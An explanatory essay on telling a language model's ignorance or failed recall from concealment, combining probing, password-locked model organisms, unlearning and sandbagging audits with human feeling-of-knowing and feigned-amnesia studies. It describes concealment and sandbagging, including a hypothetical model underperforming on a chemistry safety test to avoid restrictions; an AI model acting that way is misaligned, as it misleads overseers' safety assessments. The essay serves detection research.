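# Whether internal signals of knowing can tell a language model's ignorance from concealment

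## What ignorance, failed recall and concealment have in common

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, and it can then reproduce many of the facts in that writing when asked. When it fails to give a fact, it may not have learned the fact, may be unable to recall it, or may be withholding it. The reply can look the same in all three cases, so researchers have begun to look for the difference in the numbers the model computes while producing its reply.

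*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) includes the question "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The answer is Oasis. If a model replies "I don't know", at least six different states could have produced that reply.

The plainest is ignorance. The training text never mentioned the gig, or mentioned it so rarely that nothing stuck.

The error may instead be a recall failure, in which the model has stored the fact but can't produce it when asked. Calderon and colleagues test for storage by giving the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and checking whether it completes the passage correctly, or answers a question placed at the end of it, more than half the time. Passing in either format makes the fact "encoded". They turn off step-by-step reasoning for this test so that the model can't infer an answer it hasn't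 stored. To count as knowing the fact, the model must also correctly answer four questions about it, two of which run in the reverse direction. A model can name the Boardwalk when asked about Oasis, for example, but fail to answer when asked about the Boardwalk. The same researchers have measured how errors divide between missing facts and failed recall.

A third possibility is that the model computed the answer but lost it at the output step. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, call this miscalibration. The output step can have a constant bias towards one reply that outweighs whatever the rest of the computation found. Similarly, a bathroom scale that reads ten kilos heavy still ranks people correctly by weight, but it can put someone of healthy weight in the overweight range.

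Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know". *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou et al., 2026) describes the usual method: put many questions to the model, keep the answers it gets right, replace each wrong answer with "I don't know", and train on the result. This is meant to make the model abstain when it would otherwise make something up. But some of the right answers are lucky guesses, and some of the wrong ones come from formatting problems rather than ignorance, so the training can teach the model to abstain on facts it knows, which the paper calls over-abstaining.

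The developers may also have tried to remove the fact through a kind of training called unlearning. Or the model may be concealing the fact, reporting ignorance even though it can give the answer.

| State behind "I don't know" | Is the fact stored? | Can the model retrieve it? | Is the report accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encoded | No | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | Not when asked this way; perhaps with a cue or time to reason | Yes about what it can produce, no about what it stores |
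| Miscalibrated output | Yes | Yes, but the last step overrides the result | No |
| Trained abstention | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes if the model would have answered wrongly; no if it over-abstains |
| Unlearning | No if the training removed the fact; yes if it only suppressed it | No after removal; often by another route after suppression | Yes after removal; doubtful after suppression |
| Concealment | Yes | Yes | No |

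Trained abstention and unlearning have no fixed entries because they are kinds of training, while the other rows describe conditions the model is in. Either kind can leave the model actually ignorant, or in a state that an outsider would struggle to tell from concealment.

### What counts as concealment

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) defines knowing and concealing by behaviour alone. A model knows the answer to a question if it answers correctly in an honest condition, meaning one with no pressure to conceal. It conceals the answer if it knows it in this sense but outputs a different one. Dingeto works with multiple-choice questions. For open questions, concealment should also include claiming not to know an answer that the model can produce under honest conditions.

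Nothing in this mentions why. Imagine a shop's assistant whose operator has told it to reply "I don't know" to any question about next year's prices. Then imagine a model that gives wrong chemistry answers on a safety test because its reasoning links a high score to tighter restrictions. The shop's assistant is carrying out an authorised refusal and the chemistry model is lying strategically, and both conceal. (An open refusal, such as "I can't discuss that", falls outside the definition, since it misinforms nobody about what the model has.)

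The motive is just as unclear in real cases. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refuse to answer or assert falsehoods on these subjects, but they occasionally answer correctly, which is the evidence that they know the facts. Their behaviour does not show whether they are being dishonest or obedient. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes an artificial case in which researchers trained a model to write replies that fit a female user, but to deny knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

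Sandbagging means concealing a capability on an evaluation by performing below what the model can do. Definitions differ over motive. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) requires intent, defining sandbagging as "deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability". The glossary by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, requires only performance below capability, "potentially" to avoid scrutiny. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, also allow several causes: the model's own strategy, a failed attempt to remove a dangerous skill, or a developer who wants to fool the evaluators.

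An advantage of the behavioural reading is that two auditors can run the same comparison and agree on the result. However, the phrase "honest conditions" is imprecise. A model that abstains too often may well name Oasis once the user asks for its best guess. If that request counts as an honest condition, then under this reading the model was concealing, even if the cause was innocent.

### Why the reply cannot settle it

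An overseer is anyone who has to make a decision based on a model's behaviour, such as a developer's safety team or a government tester. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that underperformance during testing could lead to incorrect safety assessments and policy decisions. The overseer wants to know what information the model holds and what it could do, but a test shows only what it did. Suppose a model scores low on a test of how to make a toxin. If it is ignorant of the method, the score is accurate. If it failed to recall the method, a user with a better prompt may get further than the tester. If it concealed the method, the score doesn't measure its capability.

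*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the skill itself, for instance by including a French dictionary with a translation task. If such a prompt exists but an auditor hasn't found it, the capability is hidden from that auditor, so it is very hard to prove that a model lacks a capability. Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show what it can do, such as giving it cues, time to reason or a little further training. Success shows that the model could do the task at least after that help, while failure shows only that those particular attempts didn't work.

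Asking the model whether it is hiding something does not settle the question, because its answer may be untruthful too. Patterns across many replies can reveal more than a single reply. For example, someone who scores well below chance on a multiple-choice test has probably been avoiding the right answers. But a model could conceal what it knows without producing such a pattern, and a single "I don't know" is not enough to show one.

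### What there is to read inside a model

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, and they call the numbers the model computes along the way its activations. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 32 layers and a list of 4,096 numbers at every token. Each token's list can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the list at the last token of the input can draw on the whole question.

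Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one question to the next. Stored facts are held in the weights. Activations are the values the model computes with those weights as it processes a particular question.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that, after the final layer, the model converts the last list into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Suppose only three tokens were possible after the Boardwalk question: "I" (the start of "I don't know") with a logit of 2, "Oasis" with 1 and "Blur" with 0. Their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A model that always takes the most likely token will begin "I don't know", even though it gives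 the right band a higher probability than the wrong one.

Logits come at the end of the computation. To look earlier, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property from the activations. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) build about the simplest kind. They average the activations from questions the model went on to answer correctly, and separately average those from questions it went on to get wrong. The line from the "wrong" average to the "correct" average is the probe's direction, and a new activation's score is how far along that line it falls, measured from the midpoint. For example, suppose each activation is a list of only two numbers, the "correct" average is (3, 1) and the "wrong" average is (1, 1). The averages differ only in the first number, so only that number affects the score. The midpoint is (2, 1),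 so a new activation of (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, on the "correct" side.

Other probes fit the direction by logistic regression, but most share this linear form, a weighted sum of activations. Researchers use linear probes because a very flexible classifier might work out the answer by itself, whereas a linear one can succeed only if the information is already accessible in the activations. Even then, probing is correlational, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

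The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three questions that the model answers correctly, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that it gets wrong. The correctly answered question has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

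AUROC requires no cut-off, which makes it useful for comparing detectors but can mislead anyone who has to use one. An overseer must choose a score above which to raise the alarm, and the AUROC does not determine how many false alarms will follow.

The same gap between ranking and cut-off explains miscalibration more exactly. Villuri and colleagues consider a model that must answer YES or NO, and define its margin as the YES logit minus the NO logit, so the model answers YES when the margin is above zero. If two true statements have margins of 7 and 6 and two false ones have margins of 3 and 2, the model answers YES to all four and gets half of them right, yet the margin's AUROC is a perfect 1.0. Moving the threshold from zero to 4.5 makes all four answers correct. If instead the margin ranks statements no better than chance while a linear probe on the activations ranks them well, the model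 has computed a verdict that its output step does not use. If neither ranks them well, there is no verdict that a linear probe can find. Villuri and colleagues call the case where only the probe succeeds "concealment", which is somewhat confusing because the term describes the geometry of the output step and could apply to a model under honest conditions.

### Models with a known truth

Testing a detector of concealment requires knowing which models are concealing something. Researchers therefore train models to show a particular behaviour and test detectors on them. These models are called model organisms, a term from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for subjects that are harder to study.

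The standard model organism for sandbagging is the password-locked model, which Greenblatt and colleagues introduced. They train a model on example answers that come from a strong model when the prompt contains a password and from a much weaker model when it doesn't. The trained model performs well with the password and imitates the weak model without it. Because the password contains no information that helps with the task, the improvement shows that the model had the capability all along. But the model was trained to underperform this way and may not have anything resembling a reason for doing so. Taylor and colleagues therefore call their own password-locked models an imperfect proxy for sandbagging in general.

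Unlearning is the opposite case, in which the model should no longer have the knowledge. The strictest standard in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), is that the model be statistically indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the offending data. Practical methods aim for a weaker standard. One method runs training in reverse on the target examples, which makes the right continuation less likely, and usually combines this with ordinary training on other text to protect the model's other abilities. Xu and colleagues distinguish removal from behavioural suppression, which blocks an output but may leave the data's influence recoverable, and warn that a refusal alone does not establish removal.

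Dingeto counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased if none can. This is a fairly broad definition of erasure, since Dingeto accepts that light further training may restore some of the erased knowledge.

### Two signals

Researchers read two different things from activations under the general heading of what a model knows.

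Researchers get a pre-answer signal by reading the model's activations at the question's last token, before the model has produced anything, and testing whether they predict a correct answer. The direction found by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues is one such signal. It gives each question a single number that doesn't identify the answer. A high score on the Boardwalk question, for example, suggests that the model will answer correctly but doesn't indicate that the answer is Oasis.

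Measuring a recognition signal requires showing the model candidate answers. For example, a researcher lists Oasis, Blur, Pulp and Suede beneath the question and reads the model's activations at the last token of each name. Dingeto takes questions that the model answers correctly under honest conditions, subtracts the average activation of the wrong options from that of the right one, and averages these differences into a direction. On a new question, the model "recognises" the option whose activation lies furthest along this direction. The idea comes from forensic tests that show a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes a related set-up, with probes for the correctness of each option, applied while the model is still processing the list. For open questions, Dingeto builds the list from the model's own sampled answers.

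The signals are more informative about some of the six states than others. Showing a model the right answer gives it a cue, so it may recognise "Oasis" even if it could never have produced the name unaided. A strong recognition signal can therefore accompany an honest failure of recall. If unlearning has erased a fact, or the model never learned it, the model has nothing to recognise, and Dingeto notes that the readout cannot tell these two cases apart.

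The pre-answer signal depends on the probe's training data. If researchers train the probe on honest answers and then apply it to a model that conceals, a high score next to an "I don't know" is a discrepancy worth investigating. But if they train it on the concealing model's own replies, every concealed fact is labeled a wrong answer, and the probe learns to predict the model's failures without distinguishing facts the model doesn't know from facts it conceals.

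## What the human feeling of knowing tracks

People who can't recall a name often feel sure that they know it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing, a judgment that one could recall or recognise something one can't produce right now. The judgment is right more often than chance. This might be because people can directly check whether memory holds the answer, or because they rely on clues that usually accompany knowing it, such as how familiar the question sounds. If they rely on clues, they can have the feeling without the knowledge.

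### Hart's procedure

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) reports the first two experiments on the feeling of knowing, one with 22 people and one with 16. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) describes the three-step procedure.

1. The person tries to answer general-knowledge questions, such as "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?" The experimenter keeps only the questions the person fails.
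2. For each failed question, the person predicts whether they would recognise the right answer if they saw it.
3. The person takes a multiple-choice test on the same questions. For the planet question, the options were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter.

If the feeling of knowing carries information, people should pick the right answer more often when they predicted they would recognise it. Hart found that they did, and concluded that the feeling was a relatively accurate indicator of what memory stores.

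The test uses recognition because it usually detects knowledge that recall misses. But people can also recognize the right answer without knowing it beforehand. Someone who knows nothing about planets will pick Jupiter a quarter of the time by guessing, and someone else may get there by ruling out the other three options. Even a flawless feeling of knowing would therefore predict recognition imperfectly. Researchers have since run dozens of versions of the test, with children and older adults, and with material from nonsense syllables to the names of entertainers. (The psychologist Daniel Schacter used the same ratings to look for feigned forgetting.) The feeling usually predicts recognition better than chance, but far from perfectly.

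### Measuring accuracy with gamma

Most of these studies measure accuracy with the Goodman-Kruskal gamma correlation. To compute it, take every pair of questions in which the person later recognised one answer and missed the other. A pair is concordant if the recognised answer had the higher rating and discordant if it had the lower one. Pairs with equal ratings drop out. If C is the number of concordant pairs and D the number of discordant ones, then

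gamma = (C − D) / (C + D).

It runs from −1 to 1, and ratings that carry no information give about 0.

Suppose someone fails five questions and rates their chances of recognising the answers at 80, 60, 50, 30 and 20. They then recognise the answers they rated 80, 50 and 30, but miss the ones they rated 60 and 20. Pairing each recognised answer with each missed one gives six pairs. The recognised answer has the higher rating in four of them, so C is 4. It has the lower rating in the other two, where 50 and 30 are each paired with 60, so D is 2. Gamma is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

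When no ratings are equal, gamma is twice the AUROC minus one. Here the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67, so gamma is again 0.33. This formula can fail when some ratings are equal. Suppose the same person had answered only "yes" for the first question and "no" for the other four. Four of the six pairs would then be ties. Gamma leaves out ties and would be a perfect 1.0, whereas the AUROC gives half credit for each and would still be 0.67. Gamma can therefore make people who use only a few ratings look better than they should.

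Nelson and colleagues avoided most ties by having students rank the questions they had failed. In the first experiment, 32 students repeatedly chose, from sets of three, the question whose answer they thought they were most likely to recognise, and gamma averaged 0.29. In the second, 43 other students compared failed questions in pairs, and gamma averaged 0.28. Without ties, these figures would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64.

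The feeling also predicted performance on tests other than multiple choice. In one test, a screen flashed the right answer for a few hundredths of a second, then for slightly longer each time until the student could read it. Students needed slightly fewer flashes for answers they had felt they knew (gamma = −0.16). In another, 44 students saw each missing answer for one second, counted backwards for 30 seconds, and later tried to recall it. The feeling predicted which answers they would relearn (gamma = 0.34).

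Nelson and colleagues also timed how long students searched for an answer before failing. Students tended to search longer when they had a stronger feeling of knowing. This relation was weak overall but stronger when the student had offered no answer. Search time was not reliably related to whether the student later recognised the answer. People seem to give up when they feel that they don't know the answer, even though they sometimes do.

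### Three accounts of the feeling

Hart proposed that people have a monitor that detects whether an item is in memory, and that it works separately from the process that retrieves the item. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares it to a computer's directory, which shows that a file exists without opening it. In the version Hart published in 1967, every item has some strength in memory, and the feeling of knowing requires less strength than recall does. If recall takes a strength of 10 and the feeling takes 5, a person whose memory of "Canberra" has a strength of 7 can't name Australia's capital but feels that they know it. At 3, they feel that they don't. Hart thought such a monitor would save people from searching their memory for things that aren't there. Psychologists call this the trace-access account, where the trace is the record that learning leaves in memory. As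 Nelson and colleagues point out, nobody can measure an item's strength directly, so the account is difficult to test.

The psychologists Lynne Reder and Janet Metcalfe proposed instead that the feeling comes from familiarity with the terms of the question. Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (1992), tested this with pairs of words, a cue and a target to be remembered. In two experiments, some participants generated the targets instead of reading them, which improved their recall but not their feeling of knowing. Participants had also seen half of the cues earlier, in an unrelated task of rating how pleasant words were. They had a stronger feeling of knowing for these cues, but recalled no more of the targets. These results are hard to explain by trace access, since a feeling that came from monitoring the target should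 increase when the target is stronger and shouldn't depend on the cue.

According to Koriat's accessibility account, the feeling of knowing comes from the search for an answer. Someone trying to recall an answer turns up fragments of it, related facts and associations with the words of the question. The more that comes to mind, and the more easily, the stronger the feeling. Koriat argues that people can't directly tell whether this material is right. They have no access to the missing answer beyond what the search has produced, so if the search turns up the wrong material, the feeling is misleading too.

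In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a person feels that a word is about to come but can't produce it. They can often report fragments of it, such as some of its letters, its number of syllables or where the stress falls. Koriat attributes the intensity of the feeling to fragments that keep coming back. These fragments may also belong to another word. People sometimes find the word they wanted and discover that it is unrelated to what they had been recalling.

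### Koriat's experiments

On the trace-access account, the feeling of knowing comes from a monitor that detects the right answer, so recalling wrong fragments should not affect it. On the accessibility account, the feeling comes from whatever the search turns up, so wrong fragments should raise it.

In Koriat's first experiment, 30 students at the University of Haifa saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After each string, they spent 18 seconds mostly naming the colours in which words appeared, which made it hard to rehearse the letters. They then reported as many letters as they could. Each correct letter earned a point, but a single wrong letter cancelled the points for that string, so guessing was risky. They then rated their chance of recognising the string on a scale from 0 to 100, and tried to pick it out from eight strings.

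| Letters reported | Average feeling-of-knowing rating | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12% |
| 1 | 21 | 53% |
| 2 | 40 | 51% |
| 3 | 64 | 70% |
| 4 | 88 | 90% |

These counts include both right and wrong letters. Koriat compared trials with the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. Trials with more wrong letters had higher ratings in 19 of 20 comparisons but worse recognition in 15 of 19. Two students each reported all four letters of the previous string instead of the string they were supposed to recall, so every letter was wrong, and their ratings averaged 90.

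The feeling was accurate because 89% of the letters students reported were correct. When they had retained a string, they mostly recalled right letters, and when they hadn't, they usually recalled nothing. The total number of letters therefore rose and fell almost entirely with the number of correct ones. A student who went by the total would predict recognition quite well without being able to tell a right letter from a wrong one.

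Koriat also checked whether the students knew anything beyond what they had reported. Among the 27 students for whom the comparison was possible, the number of letters they reported predicted recognition with a gamma of 0.58, compared with 0.51 for their own ratings. In a second experiment, with 24 students and five-letter strings, the gammas were 0.56 for the letter count and 0.47 for the ratings. Someone counting the reported letters could therefore have predicted recognition about as well as the student. These gammas aren't comparable with those of Nelson and colleagues, because Koriat split each student's ratings into high and low before computing gamma, which creates many ties.

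When students reported four letters, their ratings averaged 89 if all four were correct and 82 if some were wrong, so they had some sense of which letters were right. Although this seems to support trace access, Koriat attributes it to speed. In the second experiment, accurate reports came faster than inaccurate ones, and students gave higher ratings to fast reports even when the number of letters was the same. Speed would let them favour correct letters without consulting the stored string.

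A third experiment used meaning instead of letters. Twenty-four students learned Hebrew translations for 48 made-up words that the experimenter presented as Somali. When they couldn't recall a translation, they could say whether its meaning was good or bad, or abstain. Ratings averaged 50 when they judged correctly, 47 when they judged wrongly and 35 when they abstained. Again, ratings depended much more on whether something came to mind than on whether it was right. This supports Koriat's view of where the feeling comes from. But the feeling didn't predict recognition this time, so the experiment can't test the explanation of its accuracy.

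Another problem is that Koriat's students reported what they could remember before they gave their ratings, so they may simply have counted what they had just said. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016) reversed the order in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*. They analysed 25 students' answers to 63 questions. After trying to recall each answer, the students rated their feeling of knowing before writing down anything related that they knew. For instance, a student who couldn't name the star of the TV series *Frasier* might write that he was balding or that he had also appeared in *Cheers*.

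One wrong item raised the feeling of knowing compared with none, but further wrong items had no effect. Each extra correct item raised it further. This goes against Koriat's claim that right and wrong information count equally, but it gives little support to trace access. The feeling predicted recognition with an AUROC of only 0.55 overall. The AUROC was 0.59 when students could report something correct about the answer and 0.51, no better than guessing, when they couldn't. A monitor that detected the answer separately from retrieval should have predicted recognition in those cases too.

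### When the feeling misleads

If the feeling of knowing is accurate because most of what comes to mind is right, it should fail on questions that bring the wrong answer to mind. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995) used a test with many such questions. One asked for the first Roman emperor, and none of the 14 students who answered, out of 36, gave the correct answer, Augustus. The test also asked for Bob Dylan's original family name. Only six students answered, but all six correctly said Zimmerman.

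Koriat separated the 52 questions that drew mostly right answers from the 37 misleading questions that drew mostly wrong ones. The gamma correlation between students' feeling of knowing and their later recognition of the answer was 0.69 for the first set and −0.05 for the misleading set. On the misleading questions they felt surest about, students estimated an average 94% chance of picking the right answer from four options. They picked it 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

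This analysis is partly circular because a student's own wrong answer helped to classify a question as misleading. Koriat therefore repeated it using only the trials on which students offered no answer. Gamma was 0.50 for the ordinary questions and still −0.05 for the misleading ones.

A second experiment gave 30 new students five seconds to rate each question, before any deliberate search. Koriat matched the ordinary and misleading questions by how many people had offered an answer in the first experiment. Ratings averaged 76% for both kinds. When the students later chose between two options, they got 73% of the ordinary questions right and 44% of the misleading ones. On the misleading questions gamma was −0.18, so they tended to be wrong more often when they felt surer.

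The measured accuracy of the feeling of knowing therefore depends on the mix of questions, and it can change without anyone's monitoring getting better or worse. Koriat's 1993 paper gives the example of the maiden name of Columbus's grandmother. People will correctly feel that they don't know the answers to questions like that, so adding a batch of them to an easy test will raise the correlation across the whole test, even though people are no better at telling which of the easier answers they know.

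### Judging before retrieving

Koriat's five-second task resembles one that Reder developed to study how people decide whether to search their memory. In earlier work, Reder had found that people could say whether they were likely to know the answer to a general-knowledge question considerably faster than they could begin to answer it.

In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) studied the same judgment with arithmetic. Participants saw problems such as 23 × 27, some of them many times, so they gradually memorized certain answers. Each time, they had 850 milliseconds to decide whether to retrieve the answer or calculate it. Choosing to retrieve paid more, but only if they produced the right answer quickly. They chose well, and at first their feeling of knowing seemed to track their knowledge of the answers.

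Reder and Ritter then independently varied how often people saw a complete problem and how often they saw its parts. Exposure to the parts predicted the feeling of knowing better than knowledge of the answer did. Someone who had practised a problem many times could feel that they knew the answer to a new problem that used the same numbers, even though they had never worked it out. The feeling people had in those 850 milliseconds therefore didn't come from an early glimpse of the answer.

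Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. As in the 1992 study, some of the problems used an invented operation called "sharp", which nobody could have practised before. Participants earned 50 points for retrieving the correct answer in time and five for calculating it correctly, with each point worth half a cent. Those who chose to retrieve then had two seconds to type the answer, and those who chose to calculate had 25.

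The voltage at the front of the scalp was more positive when participants chose to retrieve the answer and got it right than when they chose to calculate. This difference appeared between 180 and 280 milliseconds after the problem came up, and another followed between 300 and 550 milliseconds, both within the time allowed for the decision. Nine of the 35 participants never retrieved a correct answer in time, and they didn't show the signal. Technical problems ruled out another seven, so the main result comes from 19 people.

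This is the closest human precedent for a pre-answer signal. Paynter and colleagues think it begins with how easily people perceive the problem, a kind of familiarity. The signal is also a fallible guide to what people can produce. Only 27% of retrieval attempts succeeded in time in the first quarter of the session, and fewer than half did even in the last quarter.

Koriat doubts that the fast judgment comes before retrieval. In the 1995 experiments, the number of answers that students produced with plenty of time predicted how strongly other students felt that they knew when they judged within five seconds, before searching. The share of those answers that were right predicted how accurate the fast feeling would be. Koriat concludes that the first clues were already arriving when people made their judgment. That may be so, but five seconds is much longer than 850 milliseconds and could allow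 quite a lot of retrieval. A later model by Koriat and Levy-Sadot, which Norman and colleagues describe, combines both accounts. Familiarity with the question shapes the feeling first, and what comes to mind during the search adjusts it afterwards.

### Whether an outsider can predict as well

If the feeling comes from clues, other people might be able to use some of them. In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993) had 106 people go through Hart's three steps. For each person, an observer watched the attempts at recall and then predicted which of the missing answers the person would recognise. A judge made the same predictions with almost no information about the person. The people's own predictions were the most accurate, followed by the observers' and then the judges'.

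The observers' predictions were related to whether the person had given a wrong answer or none, how long the person had searched before giving up, and how plausible any wrong answer was. People's own predictions were related to the same things, but they still predicted better than the observers did, so they had some information that their behaviour didn't reveal. In 1993 Koriat suggested, about a similar experiment, that this information is the amount and intensity of what comes to mind, most of which people never say aloud. People could have that information without being able to view the stored answer.

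An outsider who has never met the person can do better still, given the right data. Nelson and colleagues report an unpublished 1983 study in which researchers predicted each person's later performance from how many people in an earlier sample had recalled the answer to each question. These predictions were more accurate than the person's own feeling of knowing. The two results are compatible because the 1983 researchers had measured how hard each question was, while the judges had to guess.

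The 1983 result also suggests that some of the feeling's accuracy depends little on what the individual knows. People's rankings of the questions they had failed correlated at about 0.25 with how often other people recalled the answers. Someone who sensed which questions were easy would predict their own memory better than chance without examining it. To show that people detect their own knowledge, an experiment has to show that their feeling predicts something that question difficulty doesn't.

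### When memory and monitoring fail separately

Bad memory doesn't by itself make people bad judges of what they remember. In 1986 Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire tested the feeling of knowing in several groups of patients with severe memory problems. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking, were poor at predicting which answers they would recognise. Other amnesic patients predicted about as well as healthy people, although their memory was badly impaired too. The Korsakoff patients must therefore have had some problem besides poor memory.

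Paynter and colleagues cite similar difficulties in people with Alzheimer's disease and people whose brain damage affects planning and control. Both groups were worse than healthy people at predicting whether they would recognise something they could not recall. Paynter and colleagues take this as evidence that monitoring depends on the frontal lobes.

Both Hart's separate monitor and the accessibility account can explain these results. In the accessibility account, accuracy depends on how much of what comes to mind is right, not on how much comes to mind. An amnesic patient who recalls very little, but recalls it correctly, can therefore still judge well. Another patient could recall the same few clues but have lost the ability to turn them into a sensible prediction.

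## How feigned forgetting is told from real forgetting in people

*Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) reports that about 20 to 30% of people who commit violent crimes say they can't remember doing so. Some of these claims may be true, since a head injury or a very large amount of alcohol can stop the brain from storing a memory. But suspects may also feign amnesia to avoid questions about the crime or to face a lesser charge.

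Clinicians have suggested that real amnesia is patchy and begins and ends gradually, while people who are pretending report a total blank that begins and ends abruptly. Schacter (1986) points out in *On the Relation between Genuine and Simulated Amnesia* that these signs come mostly from uncontrolled observation. To check them, a clinician would have to know which patients were pretending, and patients who pretend successfully have little reason to admit it.

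### Schacter's experiments

In *Feeling-of-Knowing Ratings Distinguish Between Genuine and Simulated Forgetting*, Schacter (1986) avoided this problem by telling some people to pretend they had forgotten. Researchers train model organisms for the same reason. Thirty-two students at the University of Toronto heard a passage from a spy novel in which a man meets two others to discuss a forged passport, then gets into a violent fight. People often forget what happened just before a shocking event, so the test question was about the last thing one of the men, "the connection", said before the fight. The answer was "I'll need a photograph", which none of the 16 people in a pilot study could recall.

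An experimenter told half of the students to do their best to remember. The experimenter gave the other half the answer and told them to convince a second experimenter that they couldn't remember it. The second experimenter, who didn't know which students were pretending, asked the question. Nobody gave the right answer. Each student then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to remember it in three situations:

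- with several more minutes to think (free recall);
- with a hint (cued recall);
- on seeing the answer next to a wrong one (recognition).

They gave these ratings three times, with two minutes of thinking aloud in between.

Genuine forgetters and simulators both gave free recall the lowest ratings and recognition the highest. Both groups became less hopeful about free recall as the minutes passed, with ratings falling from 3.3 to 1.3 among genuine forgetters and from 3.0 to 1.5 among simulators. But the simulators underestimated how much genuine forgetters expect help to improve their memory. They gave recognition an average rating of 4.5, compared with 6.1 among students who had really forgotten.

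Two forensic psychiatrists, two cognitive psychologists and two clinical neuropsychologists then read transcripts of the students thinking aloud. They knew that half of the students were pretending, but they classified only 53% of the transcripts correctly, which is about chance. They marked 40 of their 180 judgments as certain, and half of those were wrong. They seem to have treated a short transcript as a sign of pretence. The students they agreed were simulators had said 125 words on average, and those they agreed were genuine had said 225, but the students who were pretending had said about as much as those who weren't.

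This doesn't quite show that the ratings distinguish feigned from real forgetting better than the experts did, because the experts had to classify individuals, while the ratings differed only on average between groups. Schacter reports that individuals' ratings overlapped considerably and doesn't calculate how many people a cut-off score would classify correctly. The experts also never saw the ratings or heard the students speak.

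Another difficulty is that many of the genuine forgetters had only partly forgotten. When they got a hint ("I'll need ___"), 60% produced the answer, and 87% recognised it. Schacter therefore ran a second experiment with 48 students, who watched a 30-minute film about a camping trip and answered two questions about remarks made just before an attempted rape. Half of them took the test 90 minutes later. A third experiment, with 24 students, used the same film but a 24-hour delay, a 21-point scale and no rating for cued recall.

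| Experiment | Scale | Free recall: genuine, simulating | Cued recall: genuine, simulating | Recognition: genuine, simulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–7 | 2.2, 2.3 | 4.6, 3.8 | 6.1, 4.5 |
| 2 | 1–7 | 1.7, 1.7 | 3.6, 2.8 | 5.4, 4.1 |
| 3 | 1–21 | 2.4, 2.5 | Not asked | 14.3, 10.1 |

The pattern held each time. Four experts read the transcripts from the second experiment, and they too were right 53% of the time.

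The genuine forgetters' higher ratings reflected overconfidence rather than a remaining trace of the answer. After the 90-minute delay, they had rated recognition at 5.3 out of 7. But when they took the recognition test after 90 minutes or 24 hours, they chose correctly between 50 and 58% of the time, which is close to guessing. The simulators did not copy this overconfidence.

The ratings detect people who don't know what real forgetting is like, not people who know the answer. After the experiment, many simulators said they had thought back to times when they had forgotten something, or had imagined being in the other group, and this brought their ratings close to those of people who had really forgotten. Someone who had read Schacter's paper could also rate recognition higher, and a language model may well have read it. Jelicic similarly worries that many suspects have had head injuries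 and know from experience what memory loss is like, and notes that others have criticised the use of these ratings to test claims of amnesia.

Schacter also cautioned that the participants were students, that the forgotten details had no emotional importance for them, and that nobody had shown that the result would hold outside the laboratory. In *Amnesia and Crime*, another article from the same year, he concluded that virtually nothing was known about how to tell real from feigned amnesia in actual criminal cases.

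### Scores below chance

The recognition test revealed the simulators more directly. In the first experiment, students had to choose between "photograph" and "money". Only 4 of the 15 simulators who took the test chose "photograph", although all knew it was right. Those who chose "money" often explained afterwards that someone who had really forgotten the answer would have trouble recognising it, while those who chose correctly typically thought it would be "overdoing it" to keep pretending.

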